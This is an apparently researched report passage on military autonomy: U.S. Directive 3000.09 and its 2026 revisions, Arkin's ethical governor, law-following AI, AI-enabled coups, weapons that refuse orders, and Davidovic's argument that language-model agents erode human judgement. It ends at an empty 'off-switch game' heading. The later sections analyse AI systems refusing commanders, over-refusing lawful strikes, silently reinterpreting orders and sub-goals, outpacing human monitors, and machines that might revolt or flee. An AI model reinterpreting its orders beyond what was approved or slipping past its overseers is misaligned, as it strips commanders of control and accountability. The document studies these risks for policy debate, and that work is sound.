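The United States puts its position into practice through Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons that dates from 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to make autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

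Michael Horowitz, whose office led the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Lawfare reports that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, have mistaken it for a ban. The revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

The directive lets people exercise judgement well before an attack, rather than requiring them to approve each one. Officials exercise it when they approve a design, a commander when choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and a crew when deciding to switch the weapon on. The American government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgement suits every weapon or situation. For the warship under attack, the decision to switch the guns to automatic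 may be enough. For a drone hunting fighters in a town, a sensible official might insist that a person confirm each target, but the directive does not require it.

American allies word their standards differently. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. None of these phrases specifies when a person has to decide.

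The directive is more exact about procedure. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before armed forces receive them. Two of the three, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. Across the two reviews, their main tasks are to verify that:

- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon's use of force;
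- the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator;
- its way of selecting targets takes account of the risk to everyone and everything else nearby;
- engineers have tested it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and can reprogramme it quickly if it does something unintended;
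- trained operators can understand its controls and switch its functions on and off;
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail;
- lawyers have reviewed it, a check that matters for the later question of whether anyone can show reliability before use.

A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets can trigger a new review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects do not need this senior approval, which fits the argument from speed. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

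*Semi-autonomous* weapons are exempt too, and this exemption matters more for software that reasons. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. The software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. Gubrud (2015) complained that the original directive permitted such weapons, even those meant to kill people. The 2023 version kept the exemption but clarified its boundary by specifying that a general class of targets, or one model of tank, is not a specific group.

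Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to send it annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029 and to notify it of waivers. These reports and notices may let legislators check the system, but the public cannot learn from them whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

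### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on *joint targeting*, the procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. The revision was not published, but Bloomberg obtained it and described it in a June report that NDTV carried. According to the new text, people initiate actions in current systems, while a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a person in the loop to a person on the loop. One passage goes further and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

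The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine's chapter on the future does not authorise any weapon, but it shows that planners treat approval of each action as a current practice they may have to abandon.

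A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said a new network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

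This could all be true today, while the doctrine describes what might come later. But the official's assurance is much stronger than the written policy. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and much of it explains how to approve weapons that work without one. The assurance also does not specify which decisions are "critical", and it presumably does not count older automatic defences as AI.

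Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Controllability* means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed, so a person on the loop could be enough. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promised "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command, but the memorandum's section on accountability is narrower. It makes commanders answerable for respecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, and does not mention unlawful attacks. Commanders' responsibility for those still rests on the law of war and the existing directive.

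As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 text is still the latest public version of the directive. In late September, РБК-Україна's *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*, another Ukrainian report based on the Washington Post, described the American review as still under way. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it.

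The Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The policy extends to contracts the idea that existing law is enough, since suppliers may not add their own limits. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval of weapons against drones. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. This faster process is reasonable when drones are already overhead, but it gives reviewers less time to find problems.

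Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners expect Hegseth to delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly. Bringing scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer could make it clearer who is in charge of them, but Vincent's account includes no new rule on human judgement.

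The American position depends on officials following internal rules, so it matters how well they follow them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after the system was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

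The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and several were surveillance or planning tools rather than weapons. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding in the way a directive is. Most teams had at least begun to follow them. The survey therefore does not show that the weapon reviews fail, but it gives little support to the idea that internal policy can replace outside rules.

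### How much interpretation the law allows

The commander at the river ordered eight drones to "stop vehicles carrying ammunition across the river and avoid harm to civilians". Existing law specifies what the commander must achieve. The drones may strike only trucks that are military objectives at that moment, and the expected harm to the families in the queue must not be excessive. The commander should also look for a feasible way to stop the trucks while sparing civilians.

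The law still leaves many choices open. Cratering the approach road, wrecking an engine and collapsing a bridge might all be lawful, but they would have very different consequences for the people who live there. The law doesn't specify what percentage of confidence is needed to conclude that a tarpaulin hides ammunition, or whether the commander or the software should make these choices.

Those who think existing law suffices can reasonably reply that the law also does not specify how much a commander may leave to a lieutenant, and armies give lieutenants a lot of freedom. The law still sets an implicit limit, because a commander with no idea how the drones will interpret "stop" has no grounds to expect lawful strikes and so may not launch them. A careful commander would settle more of the interpretation beforehand, for example by specifying the truck model, the stretch of road and the hour,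 ruling out any strike on the bridge, and telling the drones to ask when civilian cars come close. If the link might fail, the commander would have to tell the drones to hold fire when cars come close instead of asking.

But the law also binds the lieutenant, who must refuse a plainly unlawful order and can be tried for carrying one out. When a commander leaves part of an order to a lieutenant's judgement, a second person takes on legal duties. Software takes on no such duties, so they all stay with the commander, who may not even know that the drones faced a choice between the engine and the bridge. States could leave unregulated how commanders and subordinates divided the work of interpreting an order because all of them were people bound by the law, but an agent that plans for itself is not.

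Directive 3000.09 helps a little. Because the order names a class of targets, the drones would count as autonomous and need the senior reviews. The reviewers would then have to assess the weapon's intended targets. That is straightforward for a munition with a fixed list of radar signatures, but a weapon that takes its targets from a commander's typed orders has no such list. The reviewers could approve it for a narrow range of orders, or for a range so broad that they would learn little from the review about the river.

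The directive also treats an attack as unintended if it hits something that commanders or operators did not mean to target. That test works when they had a definite intention. If the commander never considered the bridge, it is unclear whether destroying it was a failure or a correct interpretation of the order.

Some analysts want the Pentagon to use the overdue revision to deal with such software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the programs that merge sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike as weapon systems in their own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the present definitions. Either approach could limit how the software interprets orders, without a treaty. For instance, the Pentagon could require the software to show the commander how it has interpreted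 an order and to wait for approval before launch, as Scout AI claims its Fury system does. The 2023 directive comes close, since it requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and suggests that these should indicate which actions the system will perform, but it does not require anyone to confirm the system's interpretation of the order.

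## The case for building legal limits and refusal into the machine

Drones that replace a lieutenant do not take on the lieutenant's duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. Some engineers and lawyers want to build legal limits into the drones, so that they hold fire when a strike would be unlawful, whoever ordered it. The more ambitious expect such machines to fight more lawfully than soldiers do.

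### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this idea at Georgia Tech with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. He set it out in a technical report in 2007 and a book in 2009. Communications of the ACM noted that it was unclear whether or when the Pentagon meant to use his system.

Arkin first argues that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin adds that a robot does not panic or take revenge, can combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can, and could watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment",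 the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes in 1988.

These advantages would matter at the river. One of the commander's eight drones could drop to 30 metres and film a suspected ammunition truck from every side, at the risk of rifle fire. It could follow the truck out of the queue and strike it a minute later on an empty road. The commander's duty to verify targets would require more checking, because more is feasible with an expendable machine. Software that reasons better could also find ways of stopping the truck that no programmer had listed.

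Not all of this carries over from the robots of 2009 to language-model agents. An agent that misread weak clues about a truck would repeat the Vincennes error even without stress.

Arkin relies on a survey of American troops in Iraq to show how much room for improvement there is. Army researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The figures on torture below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the rest from Arkin's article.

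| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

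About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property needlessly. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

The survey only partly supports Arkin's argument. HuffPost reported that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the answers do not describe the whole army. Most of these questions were about attitudes, and the 10 per cent figure covers kicks and broken property, not unlawful shootings. None of these figures shows how often soldiers attack the wrong target, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. The link between anger and abuse does support his claim that a machine without anger would avoid one cause of crimes.

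Other causes of civilian killings would remain. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, genocide and the punishment of a population, and calls such thinking alien to current AI. But genocide and collective punishment are usually policies that leaders order, and a robot without hatred would carry out those orders as it would any others.

A machine would also lack a soldier's reluctance to kill. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned that study. Arkin treats it as evidence of how hard it is to train fighters, but the same reluctance could make soldiers less willing to commit crimes.

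### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's design includes an *ethical governor*, a program that checks each attack before the weapon carries it out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Specialists generally regard it as the first program to reason explicitly about ethics, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). It works in these steps:

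1. The weapon's control software proposes an attack and passes it to the governor.
2. The governor turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It also checks that confidence in the target's identity exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay the same from one mission to the next, while others come from the current rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
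4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as a rule that the weapon must engage enemy convoys. Without one, the weapon holds fire even if no prohibition applies.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then compares that harm with the target's military value.
6. It passes the attack, changes it or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, it reports which rule was responsible.

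For the comparison in step 5, the prototype used a table of military values from 1 to 5. A target with a value of 1 justified no civilian harm, a 2 justified low harm, a 3 or 4 justified medium harm, and a 5 justified high harm. Arkin and his colleagues called these settings purely hypothetical.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule protected cultural sites, including the cemetery. In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor moved the release point of a 500-pound bomb to avoid damaging either building, but still permitted a strike that might kill somebody in the taxi. The logic worked, but the simulations were set up so that the drone identified everything correctly.

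The governor was one of four safeguards that Arkin recommended in 2007, according to the abstract in FoAM's *robot ethics*. The others were ethical limits designed into the robot's ordinary behaviour, a component modelled on emotion that would adjust the robot after a violation, and a way to tell operators who was ultimately responsible for deploying it.

### The governor at the river

Suppose the eight drones carry this governor. Before launch, staff officers program it with a zone around the bridge, a rule that the drones must attack trucks carrying ammunition, a military value of 3 and a confidence threshold of 90 per cent. One drone then proposes to fire a missile at the truck in the queue of family cars.

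The perception software gives an 80 per cent chance that the truck is carrying ammunition, because it rides low and came from a known depot. The governor blocks the attack, and the drone flies closer. It films the corner of a crate under the tarpaulin, and the probability rises to 92 per cent. The truck is inside the zone and no hospital is near, so no prohibition applies, and the rule about ammunition trucks creates an obligation to attack. The governor then estimates that the missile would kill the people in the two nearest cars, and classes this as medium harm. The table allows that level of harm because the staff gave the target a value of 3, but would have forbidden the strike if they had entered a 2.

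Two carloads of people would therefore live or die depending on a number somebody entered before the drones took off. Whether their deaths would be proportionate depends on the advantage expected from this particular attack. Stopping one truck matters much more if the enemy's guns have an hour's worth of shells left than if they have a month's worth. The governor cannot work out that advantage. It also cannot establish that the truck is military, because the 92 per cent comes from the perception software and the staff decided that 90 per cent was enough.

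Arkin's prototype could also underestimate harm because it relied on the damage radius of each weapon. A truck full of shells may explode with far more force than the missile that hits it, so an estimate based on the missile alone becomes less reliable as the software assigns a higher probability to the truck carrying shells.

The governor thus needs as inputs much of the judgement its supporters hope it will supply. Arkin acknowledges part of the problem when he lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same point about wars in which fighters wear no uniform and even people find the distinction extremely hard.

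The governor can still be useful if people supply that judgement beforehand. Given a small zone, a list of hospitals and a high threshold, it would work as a safety catch that enforces limits a careful commander has already chosen.

A governor is less suited to software that makes long plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that governors, and later programs that simulate the result of each possible action, assess single actions or short plans. Each of the eight drones could make a strike with low expected harm, but the strikes together could cut a town off from its only hospital. The paper proposes tracking how far a machine's behaviour deviates from acceptable limits over a whole sequence of actions.

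### Software that reads the law

Programmers had to translate each of Arkin's rules into formal logic, and philosophers doubt that any list of moral rules could be complete. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the translation is no longer necessary. Language models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could also track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The article therefore proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal actions even when users demand them.

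O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the user into trouble. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. On a battlefield, a henchman might spare civilians only where somebody could film the strike.

The proposal concerns AI agents in high-stakes work, especially government, including agents that might operate military drones. At the river, the software would read the commander's order together with the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement. It could take account of facts that Arkin's table has no row for, such as that the queue will clear in five minutes. If the commander lost patience and ordered the drones to fire on every vehicle in the queue, the software would refuse.

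A better grasp of legal texts would not reveal what is under the tarpaulin, though. Relying on a model's interpretation of those texts would also make the weapon's limits harder to inspect. An engineer can read Arkin's prohibitions one by one, but nobody can list in advance every way a model might interpret "excessive". A sensible design might therefore use a language model to interpret the order and a short list of fixed prohibitions to block the worst results. *Mechanical Conscience* describes recent designs that combine learned assessments of risk with explicit rules about obligations.

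Testing is needed to establish how reliably current models apply the law of war. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that agents loyal to their users will not necessarily follow the law by default. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power. The agents' legal status is also unsettled, because they would have duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically examines this idea and the technical limits in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal for law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they agreed.

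### Soldiers who refuse, and coups

Refusal can protect a country's own citizens as well as enemy civilians. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make an argument with these steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside.
2. Soldiers often refuse to help with a coup, and in mature democracies they expect their comrades to refuse as well.
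3. Machines that are loyal to a single leader would not refuse.
4. Therefore, replacing soldiers with such machines would remove one of the main checks on a coup.

A leader would not need to automate the whole army to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana, because other forces did not intervene.

They also describe how an army could acquire disloyal machines without anyone planning a coup. In their scenario, officials hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots may then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

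The argument is about machines far more capable than today's, so eight drones at a river pose no such threat. Human refusal is also an imperfect safeguard. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and many of the troops in Arkin's survey said they would not even report a comrade for killing a civilian. But a plot usually depends on many people, and a few refusals may be enough to stop it. If a plot needs 20 officers and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If 20 copies of the same model replace the officers, they will probably all respond the same way, so the chance stays close to 10 per cent. Real officers influence one another, which makes 88 per cent too high, but they still differ more than copies of a program.

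This supports the paper's recommendations that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that nobody direct enough military AI to stage a coup alone. The paper also calls for military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. Such refusals would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, if the Pentagon alone decides what is lawful.

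Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that refusal could fail in several ways. AI systems usually know less about their situation than a person would, so a leader could deceive them with false reports or retrain them on false claims. A leader with a capable AI adviser could also search for a legal argument that the machines would accept, perhaps a loophole that no soldier would take seriously. Refusing illegal orders also would not protect against someone hacking the machines, or against a developer who has secretly made them loyal to somebody else.

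### Refusal and the commander's control

A weapon that cannot refuse orders will carry out criminal ones, but giving it the ability to refuse means its commander no longer fully controls it. Better engineering could make mistaken refusals rarer, but it would not settle whether the commander should be able to override them. If the commander can override a refusal, the refusal will not stop a criminal commander. If not, the software's interpretation of the law overrides that of the person who answers for the attack.

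Armies already face this conflict with soldiers, and they limit it by requiring them to refuse only plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The same standard might suit a machine. The drones would refuse to fire on a queue of families but would leave arguable questions of proportionality to the commander. Wrongful refusals would then be fairly rare, but the machine would be little help with the hard cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

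A more sensitive machine's refusals would often be wrong. Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are unlawful. If the software caught 90 per cent of the unlawful strikes and wrongly refused 5 per cent of the lawful ones, it would refuse 18 unlawful strikes and 49 lawful ones. Almost three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon regard refusals as malfunctions and ask the engineers to make the software less sensitive. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) similarly warned that Arkin's governor might block many legitimate attacks and make the weapon militarily ineffective.

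People can also die when a weapon holds its fire. If a ship's defences mistake an incoming missile for an airliner and refuse to fire, the crew may die, although the same caution would have saved Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. If a weapon refuses to strike ammunition being moved across a river, that ammunition may later be fired into a town.

Enemies would learn to trigger refusals. Human commanders face this problem too, because an attacker must count the harm to civilians even when the enemy commits a war crime by using them as shields. But an enemy could learn a machine's reactions by trial and error, and every copy would share them. If the drones hold fire whenever they detect mattresses on a roof, the enemy will soon tie mattresses to ammunition trucks. Dummies in the back or a recording of children's voices might also work. *Humanitarian Algorithms*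 argues that engineers would have to capture a weapon and take it apart to find out whether it complies with the law. An enemy could do the same to find out what makes it refuse. The drones' makers could respond by making them give less weight to signs of civilians, but that would put real families with mattresses on their roofs in greater danger.

A milder option is for the machine to obey the order but send military lawyers a record of its objection. This would fit Arkin's idea of robots that report crimes, and it might deter a commander who expected an investigation. If the commander gave the order anyway, the report would come too late to protect the victims.

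### A machine that may refuse but not attack

One compromise is to let the machine refuse to fire but never let it start an attack on its own judgement. A strike would need approval from both a person and the software, so the commander could still stop a shot but could no longer force one. A drone that refuses to fire but returns when recalled is still under its operator's control in an important sense, unlike one that ignores an order to abort.

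Arkin's governor provides only half of this compromise. It can block or change an attack, but the software that proposes the attack does not need human approval first.

The effect of a ban on machines attacking on their own judgement depends largely on what counts as starting an attack. If a person must choose and approve each target, the weapon is not autonomous, and the machine's veto is an extra safeguard on an ordinary armed drone. If launching the eight drones with an order about ammunition trucks is enough, the software still selects the trucks, and the ban prohibits very little. The ICRC's view that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon would make this weak version look acceptable. A useful rule would therefore have to require that a person select the target. Drones that lost their link before anyone had done so would hold fire, so an enemy with a good jammer could prevent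 the attack.

An army could allow an emergency override that needs two people and leaves a record. Arkin's design already required permission from two people to change the prohibitions based on the law of war. The protection this gives depends on who the second person is. A deputy whose career depends on the commander adds little. To protect against a coup led by the head of state, the second person would have to be someone the head of state cannot dismiss.

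## The case that better reasoning makes control harder

A commander's veto, or a rule that two people must agree to override a machine, is useful only if those people still make the important decisions about an attack. Davidovic argues that with language-model agents they often would not. She thinks the same abilities that make these agents useful to an army also take decisions away from people. If she is right, engineers cannot prevent the loss of control without giving up the benefit, and a weapon that reasons better may be harder to direct.

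Her argument is about the software behind the armed drone, not the drone itself. That software does *data fusion*, which merges reports from many sensors and sources into one picture, and *battle management*, which assigns sensors and weapons to tasks. A person usually still approves the strike, but she claims this approval may explain very little about why the strike hit one truck and not another.

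Armies want agents for this work because agents can take on tasks that nobody programmed in advance, such as the hostage search described earlier. Older software needs inputs in a standard format, and when sensors disagree, it probably displays only the reading with the highest confidence. Davidovic identifies four features that let agents do better: initiative, interpretation, goal-directed behaviour and dynamic memory.

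### Four features and the decisions they move

Suppose the commander at the river is in the loop and approves every strike, while an agent steers the eight drones' cameras and merges their footage.

*Initiative* means that the agent can redirect a sensor, try another kind of analysis or carry on without going back to a person. The agent also determines when to consult someone, whereas conventional systems do so at thresholds their designers fixed in advance. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent's records show that tree shade previously changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. The agent may then proceed at lower confidence, or send a different sensor to confirm the target. Programmers could add a rule about when to ask, but she points out that the language model would interpret that rule too. If the rule at the river is "ask the commander when civilians are close", the software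 determines what counts as close, and the commander never hears about the cases it classed as distant.

*Interpretation* lets the agent use material that has no fixed format. Davidovic imagines a written report that enemy vehicles gathered near a tree line around dusk. The agent connects it with odd heat readings from the night before and flags a probable threat, though no analyst has labelled either item. In another example, a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. The agent treats the mismatch as a clue. An officer who receives only the conclusion cannot see how else the evidence could have been read. Neural networks were already opaque, but Davidovic thinks language models make this worse because their output is partly random and they interpret the rules as well as the data.

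*Goal-directed behaviour* covers the sub-goals that an agent sets and reorders for itself. Each sub-goal is the agent's interpretation of what the commander wanted. At the river, the agent might interpret "avoid harm to civilians" as "strike nothing within 50 metres of a car". When the queue grows and no truck meets that condition, it might change this to "prefer trucks at the end of the queue". These are sensible interpretations, but the commander has not approved either one.

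An agent with *dynamic memory* can respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. For example, it might rate an area as low-threat, then raise that assessment after receiving radar data resembling a pattern that preceded an ambush in an earlier fight. If it recommends striking one truck and sparing another that looks the same, the commander cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake. This makes it harder to correct the agent as well as to decide whether to approve its recommendations, because people have to recognise an error before they can correct it.

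Davidovic uses "normative and epistemic authority" for what moves from the commander to the agent, meaning the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices and the duty to form sound beliefs on which to base them. By the time the commander sees a request to strike truck four, with a short clip attached, the agent has decided which camera to use, which evidence to show, what "stop" means and whether to ask the commander at all. The commander can still refuse, which is valuable if the clip shows a bus full of children but helps little if the problem is something the clip leaves out.

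### Objections to her argument

Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions as reasons people want human judgement in the kill chain. She proposes a minimum standard that would serve any of them: if somebody asks in ordinary language why a strike happened, a person's judgement should be a key part of the answer. She then considers three objections.

One reply is that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. The diplomatic texts already allow for judgement before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people need not act at every step, but she argues that their judgement stops explaining the result once it is too far removed from it. An agent that rewrites its own sub-goals puts the result too far away. She does not say where the limit lies, and she calls this one of the most important questions in the debate. If a commander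 confines the drones to one road for one hour and rules out the bridge, that decision already explains much of what they will do. Her argument is therefore much stronger against a broad standing order than against a narrow one.

Another objection is that people could monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic accepts that real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgement. But she thinks the agent would process too much, too quickly, for a person to follow, so another AI tool would have to monitor and interpret the agent's activity. The people in charge would then be judging whether the monitoring tool works properly rather than whether the truck is a lawful target. This is a prediction about what people can manage, so experiments with human supervisors would test it better than further argument.

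The last objection is that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with a story about a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. She charges the suspect, who is innocent. She signed the papers, but the mistake happened mainly because the officer left out the video.

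The story is persuasive about the prosecutor, but the officer who misled her is human. Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to pass on, and few people conclude that they therefore exercise no real judgement. The best defence of Davidovic's argument is that when an agent filters the evidence, no human's judgement explains the strike. With an ordinary staff, the judgement of whoever filtered the evidence still explains it, even if the commander's doesn't.

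That defence works for some of the reasons on Davidovic's list, such as responsibility and dignity, which give people grounds to care who did the filtering. It doesn't work for safety, which depends on how often the filter leaves out something vital. An agent that left out vital information less often than a tired staff officer would make strikes safer but still fail her test.

### A ban, or a different view of human judgement

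Davidovic considers two responses. A ban on language-model agents in data fusion and battle management would fit her conclusion that armies cannot justifiably use them there for the foreseeable future. She rejects it as unrealistic, because armed forces and industry are already adopting them, and leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. The alternative is for governments to change what they expect from human judgement. She recommends that they:

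- stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard in places where it cannot be effective, since a nominal sign-off there is "window dressing" that distracts from other protections;
- develop new ways of testing agents, including deliberate attempts to make them fail and trials in real conditions with the people who will use them;
- require stronger oversight mechanisms, among them guardrails and parts of the control software that no language model interprets;
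- where some human judgement remains, limit how far removed it can be from the result, depending on why people wanted it in the first place.

Her advice to rely less on human judgement carries a risk she does not discuss. A rule requiring effective human judgement, if applied strictly, would keep these agents out of the kill chain, because by her own account they cannot satisfy it. Governments that relaxed the rule would give up one of their better grounds for refusing such systems. Her other recommendations don't depend on relaxing it and would be useful even to someone who thinks she exaggerates the problem.

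Her argument applies only partly to weapons themselves. She accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks from image-recognition software on one-way attack drones, so the argument does not extend to simple target recognisers. It applies more closely to a weapon with an agent on board, which would interpret its order and revise its plan. Unless somebody approved each strike, there would be no final decision for a critic to point to.

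But the four features have less scope in a single drone. A fusion system may draw on thousands of sensors and months of past engagements, while a drone may have one camera, half an hour in the air and a memory that technicians wipe before every launch. How many of Davidovic's concerns apply also depends heavily on the order. Eight drones with the river order would raise most of them, while a drone ordered to hit one blue truck at a known distance from an airfield would raise few. Even a radar-homing munition can have the same problem if an agent at headquarters chose its search area and drew up the list of radar signatures.

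### Machines fit to make moral choices

Zárdai (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, arguing that only something that can bear moral responsibility should decide to kill without human supervision. Bearing responsibility requires many capacities, including having values, feeling empathy, weighing other people's needs, reflecting on one's own reasons and understanding blame. A machine that lacks these capacities does not understand the choices it faces, while one that had them would be so much like a person that it would be cruel to build it for war.

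His example is an American patrol in Afghanistan approaching a house known to have sheltered Taliban fighters. The people inside sent out a child to look after the animals and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers had intelligence that an ambush was likely, and Zárdai thinks they could have treated the child as a combatant gathering information. They held their fire and dispersed. He considers compassion the most plausible explanation. The example shows that compassion can restrain soldiers, but a simple rule against firing on children would have had the same result.

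The risks Zárdai describes matter more for control. A machine with a human-like mind might also suffer from weakness of will, boredom, fear, anger, temptation and corruption, or want to revolt or flee. A radar-homing munition has none of these problems. Zárdai adds that such a machine would perform within the human range, so an army would gain little from it. To do much better than humans, it would have to process information differently, and then people might not understand what it was doing or why.

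Zárdai does not show that the human failings must come with the moral capacities. Fear and boredom in people have a lot to do with having a body that evolved to survive, and engineers would have no obvious reason to reproduce them. He also assumes that a machine with the other capacities would be conscious, whereas Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. A narrower version of the argument avoids both problems. Zárdai's list of capacities includes choosing and revising goals, and a machine that can do this can conclude that its orders are wrong. People would want this during a coup, but it is dangerous whenever the machine is mistaken.

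He allows one exception, for simple machines that have a carefully set range of deployment and whose operators completely understand the targeting and can explain it to a court. He expects such machines to manage only much more primitive tasks than a person can.

### The off-switch game

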